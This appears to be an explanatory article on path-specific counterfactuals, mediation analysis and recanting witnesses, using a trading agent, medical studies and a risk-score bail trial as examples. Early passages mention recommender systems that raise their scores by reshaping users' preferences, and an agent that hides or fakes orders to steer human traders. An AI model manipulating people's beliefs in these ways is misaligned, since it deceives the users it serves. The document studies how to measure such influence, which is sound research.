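# Path-specific counterfactuals: separating an AI's direct effects from those that run through human responses

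## Causal models and the parts of an effect

Path-specific counterfactuals are a tool of causal inference, the part of statistics and computer science that deals with cause and effect. They divide the effect of an action among the routes by which the action reaches an outcome. Epidemiologists wanted this division to work out, for instance, how much of the benefit of quitting smoking comes from avoiding high blood pressure and how much comes by other routes. AI safety researchers adopted the tool because AI systems often affect the world through people, who see what a system did and react, so the outcome depends on both the action and the reaction.

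Judging an AI's action by comparing its outcome with the one another action would have produced can mislead when people respond to what the AI does. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. An AI chooses treatments for an intensive-care patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The AI picks treatment C and the patient does badly. Suppose the patient would probably have done well if the AI had picked treatment E. E may still be no better for the patient than C, because picking E might have prompted the clinician to step in and order something else.

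The clinician here can override the AI or repair what it did. If the clinician does nothing, the AI's choice takes effect, so the AI can affect the patient both directly and through the clinician. When a judge reads an AI's risk score before setting bail, the score can affect the defendant only through the judge, if nobody else sees it. An AI can also change people themselves. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses recommender systems that score well by making users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they already have. The human response is then a shift in what someone believes or wants, which the person may never notice.

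### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The equations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

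An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the knob and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob, because changes pass only from causes to their effects.

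Counterfactuals need one more step, because they concern a particular occasion about which something is already known. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lawn where the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. To work out whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off, we first infer the noise. The sprinkler is on, so it is not raining, and the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero. We then switch the sprinkler off in the model and recompute, which gives no rain, no sprinkler and no green grass. Without the first step, we would have put the chance of green grass at 30%.

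An invented trading agent will serve for the rest of the definitions. The agent places a large sell order ($a=1$) or none ($a=0$). Human traders then sell ($h=1$) or hold ($h=0$). They sell with probability 0.8 after the order and 0.3 without it. The chance that the price crashes ($y=1$) depends on both:

| | Traders hold | Traders sell |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Large order | 0.2 | 0.7 |

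The graph has three arrows: from the order to the traders, from the traders to the price, and from the order directly to the price. The traders' response is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from the action to the outcome. Every effect below is defined by comparing the agent's action with a reference action, which here is placing no order. A different reference, such as placing the same order in small slices over a week, would change all the figures, and the choice of reference can matter morally.

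To turn the table into a structural model, let $U_H$ and $U_Y$ be independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Traders sell if $U_H$ is below their probability of selling, and the price crashes if $U_Y$ is below the probability in the table. Suppose the agent sold, the traders sold and the price crashed, and we want to know whether it would have crashed without the agent's order. Given what happened, $U_H$ must have been below 0.8 and $U_Y$ below 0.7. If we remove the order but keep $U_H$ and $U_Y$ the same, the traders would still have sold with probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The price would still have crashed with probability 0.4/0.7 if they sold and 0.1/0.7 if they held. The overall probability of a crash without the order is therefore about 0.30.

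That answer depends heavily on how noise enters the model. Suppose instead that there is a separate random draw for each possible outcome: one for the traders' response with the order, another for their response without it, and one for the price in each cell of the table. We can then learn nothing from the actual day about what would have happened without the order, and the answer falls to 0.19. No experiment could distinguish the two models, because they produce the same frequencies under every intervention. Claims about a single event therefore need stronger assumptions than averages over many events do. The quantities that follow are averages, and they are the same in both models.

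### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write $H_a$ for what the traders would do if the agent took action $a$, and $Y_{a,h}$ for the outcome with the order set to $a$ and the traders' response set to $h$. When everyone reacts as they naturally would, the outcome is $Y_a = Y_{a,H_a}$. The total effect is

$$TE = E[Y_1] - E[Y_0].$$

With the order, the chance of a crash is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Without it, the chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The total effect is 0.41.

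Splitting this number takes an odd sort of counterfactual, in which the price responds to one action and the traders to another. Robins and Greenland, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), worked on the problem for epidemiology and called their central quantity the "pure" direct effect. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), adopted the definition, renamed it the natural direct effect, and extended the approach to effects along any chosen set of arrows. The natural direct effect changes the action while the mediator keeps the value it would have had under the reference action:

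$$NDE = E[Y_{1,H_0}] - E[Y_0].$$

The natural indirect effect does the reverse. The reference action stays, and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the new action:

$$NIE = E[Y_{0,H_1}] - E[Y_0].$$

In the trading example the first mixed case, with the order in the market and traders behaving as if there were none, gives a crash probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The second, with no order and traders behaving as if there were one, gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. So there are four probabilities to compare:

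| | Traders behave as they would without the order | Traders behave as they would with it |
|---|---|---|
| No order in the market | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Order in the market | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The natural direct effect is 0.35 − 0.19 = 0.16, and the natural indirect effect is 0.34 − 0.19 = 0.15.

These mixed cases can arise in practice. Pearl gives the example of a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The natural direct effect is what the decision would achieve if the competitor never learned of it. The natural indirect effect is what the firm would achieve by bluffing, so that the competitor reacts to a decision the firm hasn't carried out. The trading agent could similarly conceal its order from the human traders, or make them believe in an order that doesn't exist.

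### Why not just hold the people fixed?

A simpler way to take people out of the comparison is to fix their response at one value and vary only the action. This gives a controlled direct effect for each value of the mediator. If the traders always hold, the order raises the chance of a crash from 0.1 to 0.2, an effect of 0.10. If they always sell, it raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, an effect of 0.30. The natural direct effect is the average of the two, weighted by how often traders hold and sell when there is no order: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16.

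Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If the aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the drug does have a controlled direct effect. The controlled effect is useful to someone who can set the mediator, such as a doctor who prescribes the aspirin or an exchange that halts human trading. Someone who wants to know what the action did given how people behave when left alone would use the natural effect.

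A controlled direct effect also has no indirect counterpart. Holding the traders fixed blocks the path through them, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct arrow from the order to the price. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the part of the effect that stopping the humans would prevent. A halt that kept every human trader from selling would cut the effect of the order from 0.41 to 0.10, so about three quarters of the effect is preventable in this way. This is considerably more than the share that the order causes through the humans, because some traders would have sold anyway and the order does more damage on the days when they do. A regulator would therefore be wrong to read the preventable share as the human share of the cause, although Robins and Greenland showed that the preventable share is often easier to estimate.

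Another reading of "had the response stayed the same" considers only the occasions on which the response would in fact have stayed the same. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of Robins's work, traces this idea to a 1986 paper of his and lists its drawbacks. In the first version of the trading model, which uses one random number for the traders, they would sell with or without the order on 30% of days and hold with or without it on 20%. An effect computed only for those days leaves out the other half, when the order changes what the traders do, and those are the days that matter most for studying human responses.

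### The missing 0.10

The natural direct effect of 0.16 and the natural indirect effect of 0.15 add up to 0.31, but the total effect is 0.41. The gap comes from interaction, because the order and human selling together raise the chance of a crash by more than the sum of what each does alone. Starting from a quiet market, the order alone adds 0.1 to that chance and human selling alone adds 0.3, but together they add 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the sum. The order raises the probability of human selling by 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the bottom right cell of the first table held 0.5 instead of 0.7, there would be no interaction and the two parts would sum exactly to the total, as they do in any linear model.

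This 0.10 requires both the order and the traders' extra selling, so it cannot appear in either mixed case. In one, the traders do no extra selling because they behave as if there were no order, and in the other there is no order.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate this with a medical example. Some risk factors cause damage that heals once the risk factor is gone, so the damage leads to disease only while the risk factor persists. The paper suggests acid reflux, which inflames the gullet and can lead to cancer there, as an example. Other causes, such as a high dose of radiation, do lasting damage that leads to illness even after the exposure ends. The 0.15 is like the lasting damage, because frightened traders would do that much harm even if the order vanished as soon as they saw it. The 0.10 is like the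 damage that heals, because it occurs only if the order remains in the market while they sell.

A total effect can come entirely from the interaction between the direct and indirect paths. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and its natural indirect effect is zero because the activated protein does nothing without the drug. Patients who take the drug still get better. If an AI system's effect worked the same way, an auditor who looked only at the two natural effects would conclude that the system had no effect, either directly or through people.

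How much of the 0.41 ran through the human traders depends on which part is switched first. With no order, the chance of a crash is 0.19. Adding the traders' reaction first raises it to 0.34, and then adding the order itself raises it to 0.60, so the traders' reaction contributes 0.15, or 37% of the total. Adding the order first raises the chance to 0.35, and the traders' reaction then adds 0.25, or 61%. Robins and Greenland named the 0.25 the total indirect effect. It and the natural direct effect, here 0.16, always sum to the total effect. Pearl gets the same total by taking the direct effect of going from no order to order and subtracting the indirect effect of going back again, which here gives 0.16 − (−0.25) = 0.41.

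No fact about the market determines which switching sequence is correct. The 0.25 measures what the human reaction added once the order was in the market, while the 0.15 measures what the agent's influence on people would have done by itself. Reporting a single percentage for the human share means choosing between these measures, and the choice can move the share from well under half to well over it. It is therefore safer to report 0.16, 0.15 and 0.10 separately.

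The natural direct effect of 0.16 also depends on human behavior. Ikram and VanderWeele describe a fourfold split in which the natural direct effect has two components. In the trading example, 0.10 is the order's effect when no human sells (it equals the missing 0.10 only by coincidence). The other 0.06 arises because traders sometimes sell without any prompting, and the order is more dangerous when they do. The same agent's natural direct effect would be 0.10 in a market where humans never sell unprompted and 0.30 in one where they always do. This weakens one common reason for wanting direct effects. Pearl retells the case of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. He argues that the pill's direct effect is the more useful number because it is a stable biological fact that carries over from one population to another. That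 holds when the pill and pregnancy do not interact. When an AI's action and the human response do interact, the direct effect depends on both the AI and the people around it.

### The assumption behind the arithmetic

The figures 0.35 and 0.34 came from multiplying probabilities, such as the 0.3 chance that traders sell without an order and the 0.7 chance of a crash when there is both an order and selling. This assumes that the noise in the traders' response is independent of the noise in the price. In symbols, $Y_{a,h}$ is independent of $H_{a'}$ for every $a$, $h$ and $a'$, including when $a$ and $a'$ differ.

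This could fail. A rumour one morning might make traders jumpy and also drive buyers away. The days when traders would sell unprompted would then tend to be days when the market is fragile, so the product would be too low. An experimenter who could randomly assign both the order and the traders' response would get the table of crash probabilities right despite the rumour.

However, no experiment can measure the cases where $a$ and $a'$ differ. These cases concern how the price would respond to the order on days selected by what the traders would have done without it, and nobody can observe the same day both with and without the order. Statisticians call an assumption about such cases a cross-world assumption. Robins and Greenland proved that even a crossover trial, in which each subject receives the treatment at one time and not at another, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without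 special assumptions.

The cross-world assumption makes a large difference even in this small example. If we drop it but keep every probability that an experiment could establish, the 0.35 could be anywhere from zero to 0.50. It would reach 0.50 if the days on which traders sell unprompted were all days on which the order and selling together cause a crash, and the order alone caused crashes only on other days. The natural direct effect could therefore lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.31, while the total effect stays at 0.41. The assumption is still standard. Ou, He and Nabi (2026) rely on it in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* and add a method for checking how far estimates move when it fails in particular ways.

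In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) tie direct effects to things someone could do by splitting an action into components, an approach they say was suggested by a thought experiment of Pearl's. A sell order, for example, consists of an execution, which moves the price, and a display, which traders see. If the agent can execute without displaying, then an ordinary experiment with hidden orders measures the case that gave 0.35, provided that a hidden execution does not alert traders by some other route and that a display without an execution does not move the price by itself. Whether an action can be split this way is an empirical question. Such a split is plausible for orders on an exchange, but much less so for a conversation with a chatbot, where the same words both inform and persuade a person.

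### Direct relative to a graph

A direct effect of an action on an outcome is one that passes through no other variable in the model, though it may pass through steps the model leaves out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Directness is relative to a variable set", so adding a variable can turn a direct cause into a mediated one.

In the trading example, suppose the order moves the price only because market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy, see it and withdraw their bids. Adding the market makers to the graph removes the direct arrow from order to price. The 0.16 is then entirely an indirect effect through the market makers, although neither the market nor any probability in the tables has changed. If the market makers are people, an analyst who attributed the 0.16 to the AI alone was counting one group of human responses and overlooking another.

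A reader of the post by Hammond and colleagues raised a more general version of this point, objecting that something must first divide the world into variables, and that an AI might divide it differently from a human. The reply was that once people agree on the variables, and on how to measure and set each one, the causal relations among them are the same for every observer. Both can be true. Given the three-variable graph, the natural direct effect of the order is 0.16 for every observer. But that figure describes only the effect that bypasses the traders in the graph, and some of that effect may still run through people the graph leaves out.

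## Effects along chosen paths, and what data can show about them

Adding market makers to the graph of the trading example turned a direct effect into an indirect one. Extra variables also create new routes from the action to the outcome, and some of these reach people only after passing through something else. Anyone asking how much of the harm came through people must then specify which routes count. A path-specific effect is the effect an action has through only a chosen set of arrows in the graph. Natural direct and indirect effects are the simplest cases.

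Suppose the agent's order first makes the price dip, and the dip may or may not turn into a crash. Human traders see both the order and the dip, and either can frighten them into selling. The crash depends on the dip and on the selling, and the order has no other way of causing it. A dip has probability 0.7 with the order and 0.3 without it. The other probabilities in this version of the example are:

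| Chance that traders sell | No dip | Dip |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Order | 0.3 | 0.9 |

| Chance of a crash | Traders hold | Traders sell |
|---|---|---|
| No dip | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dip | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The order raises the chance of a crash from 0.191 to 0.529, so the total effect is 0.338. The order acts along three paths: order → traders → crash, order → dip → crash, and order → dip → traders → crash.

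### Live and blocked arrows

Holding a variable fixed cannot isolate the longest of these paths, because an effect travels along it only if both the dip and the selling change. Pearl instead alters what each variable receives from its causes. The analyst chooses which arrows to keep live. A live arrow carries whatever value its source takes in the altered model. Every other arrow is blocked, meaning it carries the value its source would have had under the reference action, with the same noise. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this altered model.

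In symbols, the original equations for the dip $D$, the traders' response $H$ and the crash $Y$ are

$$D = f_D(a, U_D), \quad H = f_H(a, D, U_H), \quad Y = f_Y(D, H, U_Y).$$

To follow the path order → dip → traders → crash, keep its three arrows live and block the arrows order → traders and dip → crash. With $D_0$ for the dip as it would have been without an order, the equations become

$$D = f_D(a, U_D), \quad H = f_H(0, D, U_H), \quad Y = f_Y(D_0, H, U_Y).$$

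The effect is the average of $Y$ in this model when $a=1$, minus its average when $a=0$. Traders see the dip that the order causes but not the order itself, and the crash starts from the price as it would have been without the order.

The size of this effect depends on what the order does to the price each day. On some days the price would dip with or without the order, so nothing changes along the path. On days when the price would dip only with the order, the traders' reaction raises the chance of a crash from 0.02 to 0.14. There may also be days when the order would prevent a dip, perhaps because a large seller attracts buyers. On those days the traders would be calmer than without the order, and the chance of a crash would fall from 0.59 to 0.17.

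The probabilities of a dip, 0.7 and 0.3, do not settle how common each kind of day is. The last three columns of this table give three possibilities:

| Kind of day | Change in crash chance | One random number | Separate random draws | Order always changes the dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip either way | 0 | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| Dip only with the order | +0.12 | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| Dip only without the order | −0.42 | 0% | 9% | 30% |
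| No dip either way | 0 | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| **Path-specific effect** | | **0.048** | **0.021** | **−0.042** |

All three models give the same results in every experiment that sets the order, the dip or the traders' response. Yet the path through the dip and the traders makes a crash more likely in one model and less likely in another.

Other path-specific effects are the same in all three. If only the arrows order → traders and traders → crash are live, the dip keeps its reference value everywhere, and the effect is 0.070. If the order reaches the dip, and the dip reaches both the traders and the crash, the effect is 0.228. An analyst can therefore learn how much the order affected the crash by being seen and how much by moving the price, but cannot divide the price effect into a part that ran through the traders and a part that didn't.

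Work on mediation covers effects like the 0.070, in which a mediator responds to the action but not to the earlier changes the action caused. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives "partial" and "semi-natural" indirect effect as names for this kind of effect. The same limits on what data can settle apply if the order also has its own arrow to the crash. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) works through that four-path graph. Under the standard assumptions, the direct effect and the effect through the later mediator alone can be determined from data, but the separate effects of the two paths that begin by changing the earlier mediator cannot.

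### What the cross-world assumption adds

Even the 0.070 and the 0.228 each combine circumstances that never occur together. The 0.070, for instance, concerns traders who see an order on a day when the price moves as if there were no order. Calculating it by multiplying probabilities requires the cross-world assumption, as calculating the natural effects did.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) distinguishes two causal models that can share a single graph. The "single world model" assumes that the responses of different variables are independent of each other under any one consistent set of interventions. An ideal randomised trial could in principle test this assumption. The "multiple worlds model" also assumes that responses under conflicting interventions are independent, which is the cross-world assumption.

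Robins and Richardson criticise routinely assuming this extra independence, because no trial could refute it. Pearl replies, in effect, that people should judge such independences from the model's structure. An expert on the market can say whether a hidden factor, such as a rumour, moves both traders and prices. People can then argue about the assumption and sometimes correct it, but an expert's failure to think of a common cause doesn't show that there is none.

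Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also show which results each assumption lets us work out. The simplest interventions set a variable to one value for everything that depends on it, and the single world model is enough to work out their results from data on all the variables. An edge intervention sends different values of a variable along different arrows. For example, the 0.070 comes from sending "order" to the traders and "no order" to the price. If an edge intervention cannot be rewritten as the simpler kind, working out its result requires the multiple worlds model. A path intervention can also send conflicting values along two paths that start with the same arrow. If it cannot be rewritten as an edge intervention, even the multiple worlds model isn't enough. This is true for the path through the dip and the traders, because it splits from the path order → dip → crash only after the dip.

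Ou and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Nabi and Benkeser that keeps cross-world effects but writes them as mixtures of controlled effects, which an experiment could measure. The proposal needs its own assumptions, which concern a marker of how susceptible each subject was at the start.

### The recanting witness

Pearl found that data cannot determine the effect along the longest path in a graph like this one, even when all the noise terms are independent. He left readers to work out which other effects have the same problem. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. A variable other than the action is a recanting witness if a live path leads to it from the action, a live path leads from it to the outcome, and another path from it to the outcome contains a blocked arrow. If there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments on the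 variables in the graph can determine the path-specific effect, but experiments can do so if there is none and the noise terms are independent.

The name compares such a variable to a witness who changes their story, because the variable takes the value it would have with the action along one path and the value it would have without the action along another. In the trading example the witness is the dip, which must take its value with the order for the traders and its value without the order for the crash.

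Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a harsh drug given to AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Experiments can't determine this effect, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it would need its value with AZT on one path and its value without AZT on the other. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Whenever experiments can determine a path-specific effect, it equals one that blocks only arrows leaving the action itself.

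Farquhar and colleagues misplace a negation when they restate the criterion. They write that an effect is impossible to determine if and only if there is no such variable. They mean the opposite, since they go on to name such a variable as the obstacle to determining their own effects. They also omit the requirement that the path from the action to the witness be live. Without that requirement, a variable that keeps its reference value throughout could count as a witness, although it never has to take two values.

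A small example shows why the obstacle is real. An action $A$ affects a state $W$, which is 0 or 1. A person copies the state, so $H = W$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if $W$ and $H$ differ, and 0 if they match. Two models fit this description:

- In the *no-effect model*, $W$ is a fair coin flip, and it is the same flip under both actions.
- In the *turning model*, $W$ is a fair coin flip under the reference action, and the new action turns the coin over.

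Every experiment on $A$, $W$ and $H$ gives the same results in both models. Whichever action the experimenter chooses, $W$ comes up heads half the time, the person copies it, and $Y$ is 0. If the experimenter sets $W$, the person still copies it, and $Y$ is still 0. If the experimenter sets $H$, $W$ differs from it half the time, so $Y$ is 1 half the time. Setting both $W$ and $H$ determines $Y$ by the same rule in both models.

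For the effect along $A \to W \to H \to Y$, with the arrow $W \to Y$ blocked, the person copies the coin as it lands under the new action, and $Y$ depends on whether that copy matches the coin as it would have landed under the reference action. The two are equal in the no-effect model, so $Y$ stays at 0 and the effect is 0, but they always differ in the turning model, so $Y$ becomes 1 and the effect is 1. Even with an unlimited number of perfect experiments, the analyst could not tell whether the action has no effect through the person or the largest effect possible.

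The cross-world assumption does not help here, because only the coin is random and the assumption does not constrain how the coin's result under one action relates to its result under the other. Avin and colleagues' general proof uses the same idea, with noise that takes three values. Experiments on their two models give the same results, but the action reverses the witness every time in one model and only one time in three in the other.

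### Why repeated interaction creates witnesses

A coding assistant edits a program, a programmer reads the result and makes further changes, and the finished program depends on both sets of changes. To leave out the programmer's reaction to the edit, we would have to include the edit in the finished program while having the programmer respond to the unedited version. This makes the edited program a recanting witness. The same is true of almost any shared object that an AI changes, that a person sees, and that affects the outcome.

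With only one step, the analyst can often avoid this by blocking the arrow from the action to the person. Farquhar and colleagues show why this fails over several steps. They divide the world into a delicate part, such as a user's preferences, and a robust part that the agent may freely influence. They want to isolate the agent's effect on its reward with the delicate part left as it would have been under a default action. But the first action changes the robust part, which affects both later rewards and the user's later preferences. The analyst therefore has to use the robust part's value under the agent's action when calculating the reward, and its value under the default action when calculating the preferences. They conclude that experiments cannot determine these effects beyond a single time step.

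The same problem arises in medicine. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen discuss a study of an HIV drug with disappointing results, in which researchers wanted to know whether the drug worked poorly or patients failed to take it. At each stage, the drug's toxicity could affect both how well patients stuck to the treatment and, by other routes, their health. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), the problem arises for natural direct and indirect effects when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which in this study is toxicity.

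Analysts can still estimate some path-specific effects when treatments are repeated. Ou and colleagues allow any number of treatments, with a different set of variables between each, as long as the chosen paths satisfy "edge consistency": if two paths leave a treatment by the same arrow into an intermediate variable, the analyst must include both or neither. If the cross-world assumption also holds, there are no hidden common causes, and there is enough data on each treatment history, the analyst can calculate the average outcome from a chain of ordinary conditional probabilities, each using the treatment values assigned to that variable. Ou and colleagues apply the method to the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease, to trace how sustained smoking affects blood pressure through repeated measurements of body mass index.

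For a chatbot that talks to someone every day, the method could estimate the combined effect of all paths that start with a message changing the person's beliefs. It could not isolate the part of a message's effect that runs first through a shared document and only later through the person's beliefs.

The intermediate variable may also be unmeasured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with the effect through a later mediator alone, like the 0.070 in the trading example, when the earlier variable is hidden. Such methods use measured stand-ins for the missing variable, so they replace one data requirement with another. They don't recover the effect along order → dip → traders → crash, which can't be recovered even when the dip is measured.

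### Simulating and bounding the effect

Someone who has the full structural model, including its noise, can calculate a path-specific effect. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the calculation, which runs every altered version of the model under each possible setting of the noise and averages the results. A simulator's designer knows how the coin would have landed under both actions, and Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they propose computing their effects in simulation.

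It is hard to know whether the simulator is right about people. The no-effect model and the turning model are both simulators, and no test against experimental data could show which is correct. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) offers a way to separate the part of a model that experiments can usually test from the counterfactual part, which the analyst chooses. Analysts who report a simulated path-specific effect should state that choice, and preferably also give results for other choices that fit the data equally well.

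Reporting a range avoids the choice. In the trading example the range runs from −0.042 to 0.048, assuming that the noise in the dip, the traders' response and the crash is independent, and it would be wider without that assumption. In the coin example it runs from 0 to 1. Reporting such ranges is honest, but a regulator may not be able to tell from them even whether human reactions to the dip made matters better or worse. A further assumption can narrow them. In the trading example, assuming that the order never prevents a dip gives an answer of exactly 0.048.

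The range is wide because a dip and human selling interact. Separately they raise the chance of a crash by 0.1 and 0.2, but together they raise it by 0.8. If their joint effect were just the sum, 0.3, the path-specific effect would be 0.048 in all three columns of the table. Linear models have no such interactions, which is why, as Avin and colleagues note, they avoid the recanting witness problem. An experiment that set both the dip and the selling could check for an interaction, but there is often good reason to expect one when AI and human actions combine.

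### Changing the question

Interventional effects replace the mediator's value on a particular occasion with a random draw from the values it takes under one action or the other, so nobody needs to know what would have happened on the same day under a different action. In the trading example, one such effect compares showing traders a price report from a randomly chosen day with an order to showing them one from a randomly chosen day without an order. In both cases, there is no order in the market when traders see the report. Using reports from days with an order raises the chance of a reported dip by 0.4, a reported dip raises the chance of selling by 0.6, and selling raises the chance of a crash by 0.35 on average. The effect on the chance of a crash is the product, 0.084.

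The interventional effect of 0.084 is well above 0.048, the largest path-specific effect compatible with the data. On days when the price would have dipped anyway, traders in the real market already know about the dip, and their selling does the most damage. Random reports give them fresh news of a dip on some of those days. The 0.084 is useful to someone who might actually replace the price feed, but it doesn't measure how much of the order's effect ran through the dip and the traders. In the coin example, the corresponding interventional effect is 0 in both models, so it would miss the whole effect in the turning model.

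The error can also go the other way. Ou and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Miles that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the treatment affects no individual's outcome through the mediator. Suppose a chatbot changes the beliefs of half its users, who have no power to act on them. The other half would act on the new belief, but the chatbot never persuades them. If an analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart assigns each user a belief drawn at random from those held by the chatbot's users, half of those able to act will receive the new belief and act on it. The interventional effect is then 0.25, even though the chatbot changes no one's actions through belief. Drawing beliefs separately within each group would remove the error, but that requires data on which group each user is in.

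### Showing people one action while carrying out another

An edge intervention can sometimes be carried out as a real experiment. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise using edge interventions only where one can conceive of assigning just the component of a treatment that has a particular consequence. For example, if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, smoking nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as not smoking. Effects defined by splitting an action into components, as with the sell order's execution and display, are called separable effects.

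*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the distributive law of arithmetic to show why control over arrows reveals more than control over variables. The formulas $x(y+z)$ and $xy+xz$ always give the same answer, so setting $x$, $y$ and $z$ cannot distinguish a system that computes one from a system that computes the other, but changing $x$ in only one of the two products can. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experimental form of this control, due to Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in which the experimenter randomises the value that some of a variable's direct effects receive while the others receive the original value. The paper adds that an arrow in a graph does not show that anyone can do this.

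If the exchange hid the agent's order from the traders, it would block the arrow order → traders, and the order would then raise the chance of a crash by 0.228. That figure still includes the effect of human selling, because traders can see the price dip that the hidden order caused. To remove that effect too, the exchange would have to show them the price as it would have been that day without the order, and nobody has that price. Showing them recorded prices from another day would measure an interventional effect instead.

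With software, it is sometimes possible to get around this obstacle. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates as a case where someone might establish how the same unit responds to two conflicting inputs. A bank's fraud-scoring program is similar, if the bank can run its old and new versions on the same transaction. Suppose the score triggers automatic limits on an account and also goes to a human reviewer, who can freeze the account. The bank could apply the limits using the old score while showing the reviewer the new one. By comparing the results with cases where the limits and the reviewer both use the old score, the bank could measure the new program's effect through the reviewer alone, even though the score is a recanting witness.

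This works only if the reviewer doesn't notice the mismatch, and it means deceiving an employee about a decision that affects a customer. It also works best for the first decision. By the next decision, the program's inputs may include what the reviewer and the customer did in response to the first, and the bank cannot observe what the same people would have done otherwise.

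## Trials and platform studies that measure human responses

Trials of AI advice are simpler than the bank's experiment with two versions of a score. They show a person an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, usually chosen at random, and hide it in others. If the recommendation can affect the outcome only through that person's decision, the graph has no direct arrow from the AI to the outcome. $Y_{a,h}$ then depends only on $h$, so the natural direct effect is zero and the natural indirect effect equals the total effect. This is the easiest case in which to measure an effect through people, because a randomised trial can measure the total effect without any cross-world assumption.

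### A judge with and without risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or to require a cash bail deposit first. The Public Safety Assessment is an algorithm that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

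An arrested person would hardly know or care whether the judge had seen the scores, so Imai and colleagues assume that the scores affect later behavior only through the judge's decision. Their counts for 1,891 cases give these percentages:

| | Judge without scores (943 cases) | Judge with scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
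| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

On average, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what people did afterwards, but these averages hid the judge's response to the scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). Since the share of signature bonds barely moved, the judge must have become stricter in some cases and more lenient in about as many others.

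It is harder to tell whether that response improved the decisions. Imai and colleagues divide people into those who would offend only if released, those who would offend either way and those who would not offend at all. Estimating how the scores affected each group requires data on everything the judge took into account. The data leave out what the judge sometimes heard about a person's job or family, so the researchers also check how much such gaps could change the results. They find suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high risk scores.

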